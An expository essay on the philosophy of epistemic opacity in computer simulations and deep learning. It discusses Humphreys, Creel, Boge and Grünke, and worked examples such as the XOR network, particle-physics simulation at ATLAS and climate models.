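# Can the opacity of deep learning in science be eliminated?

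## What does it mean to call a simulation or a neural network opaque?

A process is epistemically opaque when the people who rely on its results do not know everything that matters about how it turned data into those results. Philosophers of science coined the term for computer simulations, which physicists and meteorologists have run since the years after the Second World War. Philosophers now also apply it to deep neural networks, the trained programs that scientists use to predict how proteins fold, approximate clouds in climate models and pick out rare events among particle collisions.

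Detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, register about 600 million collisions a second, and the sorting software discards all but 100 of them. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, reports that one group there was considering deep learning for the sorting, and that physicists who wanted to check the selection called the change "a nightmare". Their worry is reasonable, because if the software discards the wrong events, the evidence of the mistake is lost too. Creel gives two general reasons for wanting to see inside such systems. Many accounts of scientific explanation require knowledge of a mechanism's parts and how they interact, and people who can see the process are more likely to catch artifacts, which are results caused by a fault in the machinery rather than by the world.

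### From a model to a running simulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) defines a computer simulation, in the narrow sense, as a program that approximates a mathematical model's behavior step by step. For example, a cup of coffee at 80 degrees in a room at 20 can be modeled by an equation in which the coffee cools, at every moment, at a rate per minute of one tenth of the difference between its temperature and the room's. A programmer replaces the continuous change with one-minute steps, so that each new temperature equals the old one minus 0.1 × (old − 20). The program gives 74 degrees after one minute and 68.6 after two, while the exact solution of the equation gives 74.3 and 69.1. The difference comes from using one-minute steps, and shorter steps would reduce it.

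The equation for cooling coffee has an exact solution that fits on one line, so nobody needs a computer to solve it. The equations for storms and galaxies have no such solution, and agent-based simulations have no overall equation at all, only local rules for each individual. In Thomas Schelling's well-known model, squares of two colours on a chessboard follow a preference for neighbours of their own colour, and even a mild preference produces a segregated board. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, stresses that such patterns appear only when somebody runs the simulation. On this view, a file of code is a simulation only while it is running.

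Working simulations combine many models. Boge and Grünke, in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, describe the simulation used by ATLAS, a large experiment at the same collider. One part simulates the collision, from the first hard scattering inside two protons to the decay of the particles that come out. Another part calculates what the detector would register from the surviving particles. This second part draws on atomic, solid-state, nuclear and particle physics. Some of its component models follow from theory, while others are little more than curves fitted to measurements.

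### A neural network small enough to read

A neural network is a function built from many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a number called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed activation function. A common choice is max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and a network with several of them is called deep.

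The textbook example computes "exclusive or" (XOR). XOR takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The two switches of a staircase lamp work like this.

No weighted sum of the inputs can do the job. Write it as w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b. To give 0 for the input (0, 0), b must be 0. To give 1 for (1, 0) and for (0, 1), both weights must be 1. But then (1, 1) gives 2, where the answer should be 0. The formula with the smallest average squared error gives 0.5 every time, which is useless. One hidden layer removes the obstacle, and the course chapter *Breaking Through* adds that a network with one such layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), in *Deep Feedforward Networks*, solve XOR with two hidden units:

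h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The value of h1 is the number of inputs that are on. The value of h2 is zero unless both inputs are on, in which case the output formula subtracts 2 from h1, leaving 0.

Goodfellow and colleagues chose these numbers by hand. Programmers usually find them by training the network, which requires a loss, a measure of how wrong the network is. For XOR, the loss can be the squared difference between the target and the output, averaged over the four inputs. Gradient descent calculates how the loss changes with each parameter (each weight and bias) and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, θ becomes θ − ε∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the parameters, L for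 the loss and ε for the step size, or learning rate.

Suppose the weight on h2 were −1 instead of −2, with everything else correct. The input (1, 1) would then give 2 − 1 = 1 instead of 0, and the loss would be 1/4. The slope of the loss with respect to that weight is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weight moves from −1 to −1.25, the output falls to 0.75, and the loss falls to about 0.14. If the other parameters stay fixed, each further step removes a quarter of the remaining error, and the weight gradually approaches −2.

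A real training run moves all nine parameters at once, from small random starting values, and Goodfellow and colleagues warn that it would usually not arrive at whole numbers. It might also arrive at a different solution. For example, setting h1 = max(0, x1 − x2), h2 = max(0, x2 − x1) and y = h1 + h2 produces the same four outputs through a different calculation. The two networks have the same learned function, which is the mapping from inputs to outputs that a network computes once training has fixed its weights. A reader who knew only that mapping could not tell which network was computing it. Nine parameters is also a tiny number compared with those in Buijsman and Durán (2024), *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, which puts the typical number of weights in the millions and the largest in the trillions.

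### Humphreys's definition

For Humphreys, a process is epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent is then missing any of its epistemically relevant elements. Boge and Grünke put this into logical notation. Without a clause about the agent's nature, which by their own account does no work at this stage, it comes to:

O(p, X, t) ↔ ∃i [R(i, X, t) ∧ ¬K(X, i, t)]

A process is opaque to an agent at a given time exactly when something about the process is relevant to the agent and the agent does not know it at that time.

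Under this definition, opacity is a property of a process, not of an object. This matters for neural networks because they involve two processes, training and later use, and someone might be able to follow one but not the other.

Opacity is also relative to an agent. Greif points out in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that agents differ in what they already know and in what they want from a model, so there may be no common standard for what they ought to recognise. Creel gives an example from medical diagnosis. A complete trace of a program's steps would help the engineers who maintain the program but would be useless to a doctor who wants a reason for the diagnosis.

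Opacity is relative to a time because an agent can later learn what they didn't know. The XOR network is opaque to someone who has seen only its nine parameters, but no longer opaque once they have worked through the four rows of the table. Humphreys calls opacity essential when an agent's own nature prevents them from overcoming it. Boge and Grünke add fundamental opacity, which no agent of any nature could overcome.

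The definition depends mostly on the word "relevant", which is also its least precise part. For Humphreys, what counts as relevant varies with the kind of process and with the agent. One mathematician needs to see a step of a proof that another skips as trivial. Philosophers have long disputed whether users of a scientific instrument must know what happens inside it before they can know that the display shows something real. A workable reading is that an element is relevant if someone needs to know it either to justify the result or to see how the input leads to it. Even in the XOR network, a person can meet the first need without meeting the second. Checking all four outputs against the target is enough to justify trusting the network, and a person could do that without knowing what h2 contributes.

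Another problem is that one missing element is enough to make something opaque. By that measure, nearly everything is opaque to nearly everyone; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of how books are bound. Humphreys notes that readers can define partial and full opacity for themselves. Calling something opaque therefore conveys little unless one also specifies what is missing and why.

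Machine learning systems are often opaque for ordinary reasons. Jenna Burrell's influential 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"* distinguishes three sources of opacity: companies and governments keep their systems secret, many people lack the training to read code, and mathematical optimisation over very many dimensions doesn't match reasoning on a human scale. Disclosure removes the first source and teaching the second. The essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* identifies the third as a variant of Humphreys's notion. Strictly, his definition also covers trade secrets, since they too are relevant facts that somebody does not know. But the philosophical dispute concerns the opacity that remains when a skilled person has full access to the code, the data and the weights, and Creel confines the analysis to that case.

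### Written rules, opaque results

It is not obvious how a simulation or a neural network can be opaque. A simulation is a program that determines each step, and anyone who has the code can inspect its rules. Boge and Grünke, borrowing from the philosopher Johannes Lenhard, call this algorithmic transparency. They observe that neural networks have it too, because programmers wrote both the procedure that adjusts the weights and the arithmetic that turns an input into an output.

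Size is a large part of what makes a computation opaque. The ATLAS simulation can involve about a million lines of code in several languages, and Boge and Grünke estimate that this may become a hundred million once translated into machine instructions. Humphreys describes such computations as "so fast and so complex" that no person or group can in practice reproduce or understand them. Creel rightly objects to the mention of speed. Even the simplest sum runs too fast to watch, yet a programmer can read the code and logs afterwards. Length is the real obstacle, since checking a long program line by line could take more than a lifetime.

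Dividing the work among many people does not by itself produce this condition. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* describes how Gaspard de Prony had teams of human computers calculate large mathematical tables during the French Revolution. Each computer needed to understand only one small step, but the mathematician at the top could still, in principle, check every step and knew why the steps added up to a correct table. Charles Babbage modeled his calculating engine on this arrangement. The ATLAS simulation has no one in the mathematician's position. Many people contributed pieces of it, and according to Boge and Grünke, the documentation is usually sloppy.

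Even a complete trace may not be enough to remove opacity. Creel argues that a patient observer of a modest image-recognition network could follow every unit's response to a new picture and so predict the label. The observer would still not know why the network classifies pictures successfully, or how much each unit contributed. Humphreys's definition, which is about knowing elements, fits this case somewhat awkwardly, because the observer knows every weight and intermediate value. To count the network as opaque, one has to include facts about how the steps work together among the relevant elements. The wording allows this, but it extends the definition well beyond a checklist of operations.

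Greif gives a different reason why exact rules do not guarantee insight. A computer's elementary operations are the same whatever it is modelling. The builder of a physical scale model picks parts because they resemble parts of the original, but additions and multiplications resemble nothing in particular. The XOR arithmetic would be identical if x1 and x2 stood for two switches, or for two genes of which exactly one must be active, so someone has to interpret it to link it to the world. Greif concludes that computer models are inherently opaque. That seems too strong for the coffee program, whose author knows that one variable is a temperature. The argument is stronger for the hidden units of a trained network, to which nobody assigned a meaning.

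### What a skilled reader can fail to see

Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge that a competent person with full access may lack: knowledge about the algorithm, about the code and about a particular run.

Functional transparency is knowledge of the overall algorithm by which a system turns inputs into outputs. Climate models tend to lose it as they grow. Programmers join sub-models of oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation, and add kludges to make them work together. Kludges are local fixes that are not motivated by theory and do not represent anything in the climate, and enough of them can change the algorithm itself.

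Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a project to map the expansion of the universe, implemented the same model with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB. When they compared the results, they found coding errors that cosmologists had not known about. The scientists understood the algorithm well enough, but errors in its implementation can go unnoticed when the program's output is plausible.

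Run transparency is knowledge of one particular execution of a program, including the hardware and data it used. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of telescopes that hang from high-altitude balloons. If a stray particle turned the input (1, 0) of the XOR network into (1, 1), the output would be 0 instead of 1, although neither the algorithm nor the code contained a mistake. Data can also distort results in ways that reading the code would not reveal. Programs that estimate whether a defendant will offend again often rely on records of earlier arrests, and where the police arrest some groups more readily than others for the same conduct, the scores reflect that bias.

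Creel holds that a person can have any of these kinds of knowledge without the others. Humphreys, by contrast, had expected that breaking a process down into acceptable steps would also reveal the algorithm. Creel's view is more convincing for deep networks, because people have access to the steps but lack the algorithm. "Algorithm" is ambiguous here, though, because a machine-learning system contains at least two, the one that guides the training and the one that results from it. Programmers know the first in full but struggle to state the second in any form shorter than the weights themselves.

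Researchers mainly use three kinds of method to try to close this gap. Feature attribution scores how much each input feature, such as a pixel or a measured quantity, contributes to an output. A surrogate model is a simpler model, such as a short list of weighted symptoms, that researchers fit to a network's outputs so that people can study it instead of the network. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to identify the internal parts and steps by which a network computes its outputs, much as a reader of the XOR network can pick out h2 as the unit that is active only when both inputs are on.

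## What would make a kind of opacity impossible to eliminate?

Methods like these can supply only what somebody is able to know. Humphreys holds that most computer simulations are essentially opaque to people because, by their nature, people cannot know some of the relevant elements. He holds that this opacity was new in the 1940s, when electronic computers first automated the path from theory to application.

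One processor core can carry out about a billion instructions in a second. A person who checked one instruction per second, without sleeping, would need almost 32 years to check them all. According to San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, people can make a simulation less opaque to themselves by studying it, but only down to a threshold set by their own capacities.

In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) consider several meanings of "impossible". If it meant "contradictory", no simulation would be essentially opaque, because logic doesn't forbid a human from checking a trillion steps. If it meant "contrary to human essence", we would first need an account of that essence, which philosophers have disputed since Aristotle. If it meant "contrary to physics", we would have to specify which physical theory. Durán and Formanek settle for the common-sense view that people act in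 finite time and space, with finite minds. In a 2011 essay that they quote, Humphreys also refuses to attribute "unbounded memory and arbitrarily fast computational speed" to humans, even in principle.

### Three levels of opacity

Boge and Grünke extend their formula for opacity to the essential and fundamental levels. In the formulas, p is the process, X an agent, t a time and i a piece of information about p. R(i, X, t) means that i is relevant to X at t, K(X, i, t) that X knows i at t, and N(X, t) = n that X has the nature n at t. The symbol ∀ stands for "for every", ∃ for "there is", ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", → for "if … then" and ↔ for "exactly when". With O for ordinary opacity, repeated here for comparison, E for essential and F for fundamental opacity, they come to:

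O(p, X, t) ↔ ∃i [R(i, X, t) ∧ ¬K(X, i, t)]

E(p, X) ↔ ∀t ∃i [N(X, t) = n → (R(i, X, t) ∧ ¬K(X, i, t))]

F(p) ↔ ∀X ∀t ∃i [N(X, t) = n → (R(i, X, t) ∧ ¬K(X, i, t))]

Opacity in the ordinary sense means that a particular agent is missing something relevant at a particular time. Opacity is essential for an agent if they will be missing something relevant for as long as they have the nature they have. It is fundamental if every agent is missing something relevant at all times. In the formula for fundamental opacity, n must stand for any nature whatever. If it stood for human nature, beings of every other kind would satisfy the condition trivially, and the formula would mean only that humans always miss something.

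The order of the symbols also matters. Because "for every time" comes before "there is", the missing piece can be different at each time. A physicist might study one module of a simulation each year and forget the others meanwhile. The physicist may eventually have known every relevant fact at one time or another, but the simulation would still be essentially opaque to them. Similarly, fundamental opacity does not require a fact that nobody can learn, since different agents could miss different pieces and together know everything. A definition that required an unknowable fact would have to put "there is" first.

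### The demon

Boge and Grünke use a single extreme case to judge whether an opacity is fundamental, because nobody can survey every possible agent. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence, now called Laplace's demon, vast enough to know the whole past and future. Boge and Grünke need only a modest version of this demon, one that knows an algorithm's starting conditions, computes far faster than any human and can trace the errors that hardware and software introduce.

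Such a demon could work through every machine instruction in the ATLAS simulation. If it knew the training data and the starting weights, it could also repeat every step of a neural network's training. Boge and Grünke therefore call both kinds of opacity contingent, meaning that they depend on the observer. Essential opacity arises because the computation is too long for a reader with limited speed and memory. A process would be fundamentally opaque only if even the demon lacked relevant knowledge about it.

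Boge and Grünke are not certain that there is an indisputable case of opacity that cannot be eliminated. Their example from physics is the Bohmian version of quantum theory, in which particles have exact velocities that no conceivable experiment could reveal. Their candidate from machine learning is model-opacity, the lack of an explanatory model for a pattern that a network has found. It is a candidate because no known algorithm derives the explanation from the pattern. Neither example suggests that AI has made opacity deeper, and Boge states in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge* that all three levels can occur without AI.

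The argument moves quickly from following every step to understanding. Grünke (2022), in *Computer-Based Methods of Knowledge Generation in Science*, concedes in a later version of the joint paper that the demon would not gain insight at once just by executing an algorithm. The example is an oscillator with friction, such as a weight that hangs from a spring in oil. Its displacement x obeys the equation

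x″ + 2γx′ + ω²x = 0,

where γ measures the friction and ω the rate at which the weight would swing without any. Someone who applies this rule moment by moment gets a list of positions. Someone who has the general solution sees that only three behaviours are possible. If γ is smaller than ω, the weight swings with shrinking amplitude. If γ is larger, the weight creeps back without swinging, and if the two are equal it returns as fast as it can without swinging.

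Insight does not require carrying out the computation either. Boge and Grünke adopt the physicist Richard Feynman's standard that a person understands an equation if they can tell what its solutions will be like without solving it.

Grünke answers that a demon able to inspect every step would have an excellent basis for insight and would probably reach it. That is plausible, because the demon can do more than run a network. It can switch off each unit in turn, try every input and compare the results, which in the XOR network would quickly reveal what h2 is for. A large network, though, may have no description much shorter than its weights. Such a network would not be opaque to the demon, since opacity requires that the agent lack a relevant fact and the demon would have nothing left to learn. A person still could not hold all of it in mind. The demon is therefore good evidence that no step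 of a computation is inaccessible to every agent, but much weaker evidence that the computation has an explanation a person could grasp.

### "Never" and "impossible"

Boge and Grünke replace "impossible" in the formulas with "never in fact known", on the ground that whatever is impossible never happens. This is true, but many possible things never happen either. Suppose someone trains a network with nine parameters to control a lamp, a few colleagues wonder how it works, and a fire destroys the only copy before anyone looks. Everyone who cared about the network lacked the relevant facts at every moment. If the formula covers only people with an interest in the network, the network counts as fundamentally opaque, although someone could have understood it in ten minutes with a pencil. By Humphreys's wording it was not even essentially opaque. Nor does it fit Beisbart's (2021) rough idea of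 opacity as workings that are difficult to access, since its workings were easy to access.

The demon is also a problem for the replacement, because no such demon exists. If "every agent" means every actual agent, the demon doesn't count, and any simulation that no human ever fully follows is fundamentally opaque. If it means every possible agent, the definition again relies on a notion of possibility, about which Boge and Grünke had hoped to avoid strong assumptions. The easiest fix is to keep the word "cannot", as Boge does when restating the three levels.

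### Changing the agent, or the process

Whether an agent could ever eliminate a kind of opacity depends on how fixed the agent's nature is. San Pedro assumes that it does not change over time. Boge and Grünke allow it to change, since people might one day enhance their brains with implants, but they set this possibility aside as science fiction and expect colleagues and tools to help more.

Members of a team can each study one part of a simulation and share what they learn in a form the others can absorb. Boge and Grünke think individual members can come to understand a good deal this way, which is a stronger claim than that the team as a whole has the knowledge. Grünke sets a weaker requirement for justification, which is that an expert in the group must know and be able to explain each piece of it, but no expert has to know every piece. Humphreys, by contrast, thinks such computations are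 beyond any group.

Tools help if their users understand them well enough or can check what they deliver. Checking is often far easier than discovering. Someone who has failed to understand the XOR network from its nine parameters might learn from an AI assistant that h2 is active only when both inputs are on. They can confirm this with four rows of arithmetic, and then they know it independently of the assistant. A user who cannot check the answer has two opaque processes instead of one. The philosopher Andreas Kaminski and colleagues, whom Boge and Grünke discuss, raise this worry about every colleague and device that scientists rely on. Boge and Grünke grant the point but think that skilled people can make the remaining opacity small.

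As *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) argues, the impossibility in Humphreys's definition is practical and depends on limited time, money and computing power. Techniques that help people use those resources more efficiently can therefore "reduce the scope of the impossible" without altering human nature in any deep sense, though some systems may stay opaque.

Scientists can also leave the agent alone and change the process. San Pedro's example is a pendulum of length L, whose angle θ obeys

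d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For wide swings San Pedro solves the equation numerically, by simulation. For narrow swings sin θ is almost equal to θ, and with θ in its place the equation has a solution that fits on one line, θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) · t), where θ₀ is the angle of release. Nothing about this calculation is opaque to a physics student. But the substitution is off by about half a percent at 10 degrees and by 57 percent at 90 degrees, so the formula is no help with wide swings. The opacity went away because the problem became an easier one. San Pedro also raises the possibility that the expert knowledge behind such shortcuts is opaque in its turn, in which case they move opacity around without removing it.

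Humphreys allows that if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that now require simulation, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear, even though people's nature had not changed. Calling a simulation essentially opaque is therefore a judgement about what people can do with the methods and mathematics of their time, and it may need revising later.

### Which elements are relevant?

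These verdicts all depend on which elements of a process are relevant, and philosophers disagree about that more than about the demon. For Durán and Formanek, the relevant elements are the steps of the argument that justifies the result, so a process is opaque to someone who cannot access and survey all of those steps. What counts as one step depends on what the person already knows. Someone who understands a half-adder, the circuit that adds two binary digits, may take its output as justified and ignore its inner workings. In a 2018 book that Boge and Grünke quote, Durán writes that researchers want only the limited information "that counts for the justification of results".

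Durán and Formanek also defend computational reliabilism, the view that evidence of a process's reliability can justify its results. In a later chapter, Durán describes this justification as coming from outside the algorithm. The two positions together come close to eliminating opacity by definition. If only justification matters, and a good record of tests provides it, then nothing inside the computation is relevant and a well-tested black box is transparent. Durán and Formanek still accept that simulations remain opaque to some degree, and argue that the results deserve trust anyway. But it is hard to see what the remaining opacity consists of unless something besides justification is relevant.

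Boge and Grünke supply the missing part by counting insight into the process as well as justification. This is reasonable because a physicist who knows only that a classifier sorts collisions correctly does not know which property of the collisions it relies on, and may have built the classifier to find out.

For Zednik, which elements are relevant depends on who is asking, because a relevant element is one that person can cite to explain an output. If a program estimates the risk of a loan, the bank clerk who types in the application needs to know what the income and address fields mean and which output to pass on. The engineer who maintains the program needs to find the internal variables that connect those inputs to the output. Even for the engineer, individual weights may be the wrong thing to look at, because many networks represent abstract properties in ways that do not correspond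 neatly to single weights.

The choice of standard can settle the question of eliminability before anyone has examined a network:

| What counts as relevant | XOR network | Network with a billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the outputs are right | Four checks supply it | Tests on enough new cases may supply it |
| Also what each part contributes | A reader can work it out in minutes | Largely unknown, but research may supply some of it |
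| Also every physical event in the computer | Nobody will ever have it | Nobody will ever have it |

The wide standard in the bottom row makes opacity impossible to eliminate, even for a program that adds two and two, while under the narrow standard in the top row, opacity is eliminated as soon as the tests come out well.

On the better reading of Zednik's account, a person chooses a question, and that question determines what they need to know. A doctor may ask only whether a diagnostic program is accurate. Once the doctor asks why it flagged a particular patient, accuracy figures will not answer the question, however satisfied the doctor may be with them. Relevance is therefore not a matter of taste, and the account does not imply that people can get rid of opacity by losing interest.

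### Opaque in itself?

Facchini and Termine argue in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* that a system's opacity depends on the purpose for which it is used. Computer scientists often treat opacity as a property of the system itself, and so count deep networks as black boxes and linear formulas, lists of rules and decision trees (flowcharts of simple tests) as transparent. Facchini and Termine give two counterexamples. Neuroscientists who model human vision regard deep networks as more transparent than lists of rules, because a network shows how an architecture somewhat like the brain's could carry out the high-level processes of vision. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations lead to a disease will find a decision tree just as opaque as a deep network, since neither reveals the mechanism.

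They distinguish three forms of opacity. Access opacity is the inability to locate the relevant parts of a system and work out what they do. Semantic opacity is the inability to assign meaning to the information a system stores or the inferences it makes. Link opacity occurs when a system provides too little information about the causes, mechanisms or laws of the phenomenon scientists use it to model. The biologist could read every branch of the decision tree, and so face neither access nor semantic opacity, but still learn nothing about how the disease arises.

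The two cases show a little less than Facchini and Termine claim. The biologist and the computer scientist need not disagree about the decision tree, because the biologist is asking about a disease and the computer scientist about a program. If two people with the same training both ask how a program reaches its output, ten rules are easier to follow than a billion weights. Facchini and Termine themselves list the size and format of a system among the causes of access opacity. Opacity therefore depends on the system as well as on the person trying to understand it.

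Anyone who calls a process opaque should be able to say what is unknown, to whom, and what would reveal it. A developer who trained a network and kept no records does not know the values the weights took during training, but an exact repeat of the run would recover them. The developer also does not know what the hidden units contribute. Experiments on the network might reveal that, though perhaps not in a form a person could hold in mind. If the network has found a new pattern in nature, the reason for the pattern may be unknown to everyone, and no known procedure is guaranteed to find it.

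## How far can the opacity of computer simulations be overcome?

The ATLAS simulation is too long for anyone to check line by line, but Boge and Grünke argue that the physicists who use it have overcome most of its opacity. Other philosophers doubt that climate scientists can do the same with their models. The dispute is about how much modellers have learned so far and whether anything prevents them from learning more.

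### Particle collisions at CERN

A simulated collision at ATLAS starts with the hard process, in which two partons (the quarks and gluons that make up protons) strike each other. They then radiate and split into many more partons, a stage called the parton shower. Hadronization binds these into composite particles, and the unstable ones decay. The program GEANT4 then simulates how the remaining particles pass through the detector.

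At several stages, modellers have to make choices that theory leaves open. They must choose a quantity for ordering the successive splittings in the shower, which can be the angle between two partons or their momentum across the beam. The two standard collision programs, PYTHIA and Herwig, have traditionally differed on this. Modellers must also choose where the shower stops, because some quantities become infinite without a stopping point. At the low energies of hadronization, the usual way of calculating from the theory fails, so physicists use simplified models with adjustable parameters. Boge and Grünke question whether anyone can tell what a given combination of these choices will do.

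Boge and Grünke point to documentation as one way to reduce this opacity. The software framework at ATLAS contains about 250,000 lines of code specific to simulation, and programmers have added some 70,000 lines of comments, along with manuals and wikis. The documentation's quality is uneven, but Boge and Grünke think that with enough effort a physicist can mostly find out what a piece of code does.

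Reading the parts of the software does not show how they behave together, so the developers also test them. One set of automatic tests checks each night's build. Another, the Run Time Tester, ran every day on a group of computers at University College London and took several hours. Grünke adds that a few simulated events, ranging from ordinary processes to the production of black holes, go through the complete chain. When a programmer replaces a module, integration tests show whether the rest of the software still gives the same results as before. If it doesn't, the fault probably lies in the new module or in its connections to the others. Software developers in the field estimate the rate of errors due to bugs to be between one in ten thousand and one in a hundred thousand.

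As Grünke acknowledges, tests like these establish only that the program is reliable. The insight has to come from the physics. Physicists wrote each part of the code from a model they already understood, and the tests check whether the code still follows that model. In one model of hadronization, for example, the field between two quarks behaves like a string that creates new particles when it tears. A simple probability curve determines where it tears, and a trained physicist can see where the curve comes from without reading any code.

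Physicists can also work out in advance how some of the models will interfere with each other. Suppose that 20 out of every 100 real collisions of some type produce an extra jet, a narrow spray of particles. The hard-process calculation might supply 100 events without an extra jet and 20 with one. If the shower then adds a jet to 20 of the 100, the program ends up with 120 events, 40 of them with an extra jet, because it has counted the same kind of event twice. Physicists know where the two calculations overlap, so they make the program reject events there until each configuration counts once. In this example, it would drop the 20 events in which the shower produced the jet, leaving 100 events, 20 of them with a jet.

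Boge and Grünke conclude that the simulation is fairly transparent to physicists at the collider, and that only someone who counts almost every detail of the code as relevant could still call it highly opaque. In a later version, Grünke is more cautious and denies that any one person at CERN has full insight into all the simulations there. Grünke quotes Zach Marshall's remark on the ATLAS blog that "there are few people who really understand it", and takes this to mean that the number is small but not zero.

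The evidence better supports the cautious version. Documentation and division of labour make it likely that somebody can explain any given module. The tests are less conclusive, because comparing new results with old ones does not expose an error that was there from the start. To find such an error, physicists need real data or a second program built on different assumptions, and they have both. When PYTHIA and Herwig agree despite using different shower models, the result is less likely to be an artifact of either program.

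### Colleagues, machines and equations

Kaminski, Resch and Küster trace the opacity of simulations to social, technical and mathematical sources. The social source is that scientists build on libraries and modules that other people wrote, and the technical source is that they rely on computers and numerical methods without knowing why these work. Kaminski has pointed out to Grünke that you can't learn anything about the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, by reading the source code. Grünke replies that suitable testing can largely make up for this. That seems right for the social and technical sources in general, since a scientist who doubts a library or a compiler can try another one and compare the results.

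The mathematical source is different, because it remains even if nobody else's code or equipment is involved. For many of the equations that scientists simulate, nobody knows beforehand how the solutions will behave. A rule that fits on one line can illustrate this. Take a number x between 0 and 1, and keep replacing it with

r · x · (1 − x).

Suppose we repeatedly apply the logistic map, which replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with rx(1 − x). If r is 2.5, the numbers settle at 0.6. If r is 3.2, they end up alternating between about 0.51 and 0.80, and if r is 3.9, they jump about without settling. Few people would guess this from the formula, but anyone can discover it with a pocket calculator. In a paper that Grünke discusses, Kaminski and Schneider describe simulation as an opaque way of overcoming the opacity of equations.

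Lenhard distinguishes insight, which by Feynman's standard means foreseeing what the solutions will be like, from pragmatic understanding, which means being able to use an equation to control something. Someone who has merely run the rule many times can have pragmatic understanding without insight, because they know to keep r below 3 to get a steady value.

A short calculation gives insight into why the numbers settle for some values of r and not others. The rule leaves x unchanged at x = 1 − 1/r, where the slope of the formula is 2 − r. Each step multiplies a small deviation from this point by approximately the slope. At r = 2.5 the slope is −0.5, so each step roughly halves the deviation and the numbers settle there. At r = 3.2 the slope is −1.2, so each step enlarges the deviation and the numbers cannot settle there.

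According to Boge and Grünke, Lenhard accepts that simulations reduce insight and increase control. They disagree with Lenhard about ATLAS, because physicists there judge the components and their relations as well as the overall output. They are probably right, but particle physics is a favourable case, for reasons Grünke gives. Particle physicists do controlled experiments, while climate scientists mostly have to observe what happens. Particle physics has a solid theoretical core in the Standard Model, while climate models start from rather diverse assumptions. The collider experiments are also organised tightly enough to review new software closely.

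### Entanglement in climate models

In 2010 Lenhard and the philosopher Eric Winsberg argued that climate scientists cannot have "analytic understanding" of their models, which they define as the ability to identify how much each sub-model contributes to the successes and failures of the whole. *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons* (O’Loughlin 2023) sets out their argument and disputes it.

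A global climate model combines sub-models of the oceans, ice and land with parameterizations, simplified formulas for processes such as cloud formation that are too small for the model's grid. The sub-models influence each other while the program runs, so the output is their joint product. Modellers also develop each new part within the existing model, including its kludges (makeshift fixes), and adjust the part until the whole model performs well. Later parts then depend on earlier ones, which become hard to remove. Lenhard and Winsberg call this "generative entrenchment", a term from the philosopher William Wimsatt. *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* (2022) holds that parameterization, kludging and tuning (adjusting parameters to fit observations) are to some extent inevitable in complex simulations.

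Two parts are enough to show the problem. Suppose that the programmer who wrote the coffee program has a faulty thermometer, which puts the room at 10 degrees instead of 20, and lowers the cooling rate from 0.1 to about 0.0857 to get the right temperature after one minute. The program now gives 74 degrees after one minute and 68.5 after two, almost the same as the correct program. If somebody then replaces the thermometer but keeps the adjusted rate, the result after one minute worsens to 74.9 degrees, and a tester who saw only that number would blame the new thermometer.

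The errors can be found, though. After half an hour, the program with both errors gives 14.8 degrees, which is colder than the real room. Coffee doesn't cool below its surroundings, so something must be wrong, and a second thermometer would soon show what it is.

Some fixes in climate modelling are deliberately unrealistic. In the 1950s an early simulation of the global atmosphere became unstable because of a fault in the computation, not in the equations of motion. A grid cannot distinguish certain short waves from longer ones. For example, a wave 4/3 of a grid step long and a wave four steps long can both have the values 1, 0, −1, 0 at successive grid points. Moving air keeps producing shorter waves, so the program assigned energy to the wrong waves until the simulated flow broke down. The meteorologist Akio Arakawa fixed this with a new way of computing the flow, now called the Arakawa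 operator. It keeps the total kinetic energy constant, although in the real atmosphere friction turns some of that energy into heat.

The Arakawa operator shows that a model can work because of an assumption its makers know to be false. Modellers knew what they had assumed and why, so the assumption alone does not make the model opaque. It becomes an obstacle when they adjust other parts to fit a model that contains it and can no longer tell which successes depend on it. Even then, they can in principle trace how the partial models depend on one another, replace unrealistic assumptions when better hardware and software allow it, and choose a grid or method that distorts the equations less. Each of these takes considerable work in a model that dozens of people have been extending for decades.

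Creel objects to the conclusion that scientists should stop seeking transparency. Lenhard and Winsberg ask for one kind of transparency, the ability to trace a model's success or failure to a component, which Creel thinks is neither always necessary nor always enough. The economist Ray Fair's 1978 model of American elections very clearly attributes success to one component, the rule that the party in power wins if the economy is strong. The correlation is fairly robust, but the model does not explain it. Creel also describes the opacity of a large climate simulation as an accident of its size and of the way it grew, since a smaller program of the same kind would be easier to understand. This is a good reason to deny that opacity is inherent in simulation, but it is less help to someone who needs the large model.

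O'Loughlin objects that climate scientists do trace errors to components. When scientists at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in the United States gave their model new emissions data, its surface temperatures came out too high. They ran the model nearly 300 times with different settings and found that the main cause was in the parts that produce clouds, which respond to fine particles in the air.

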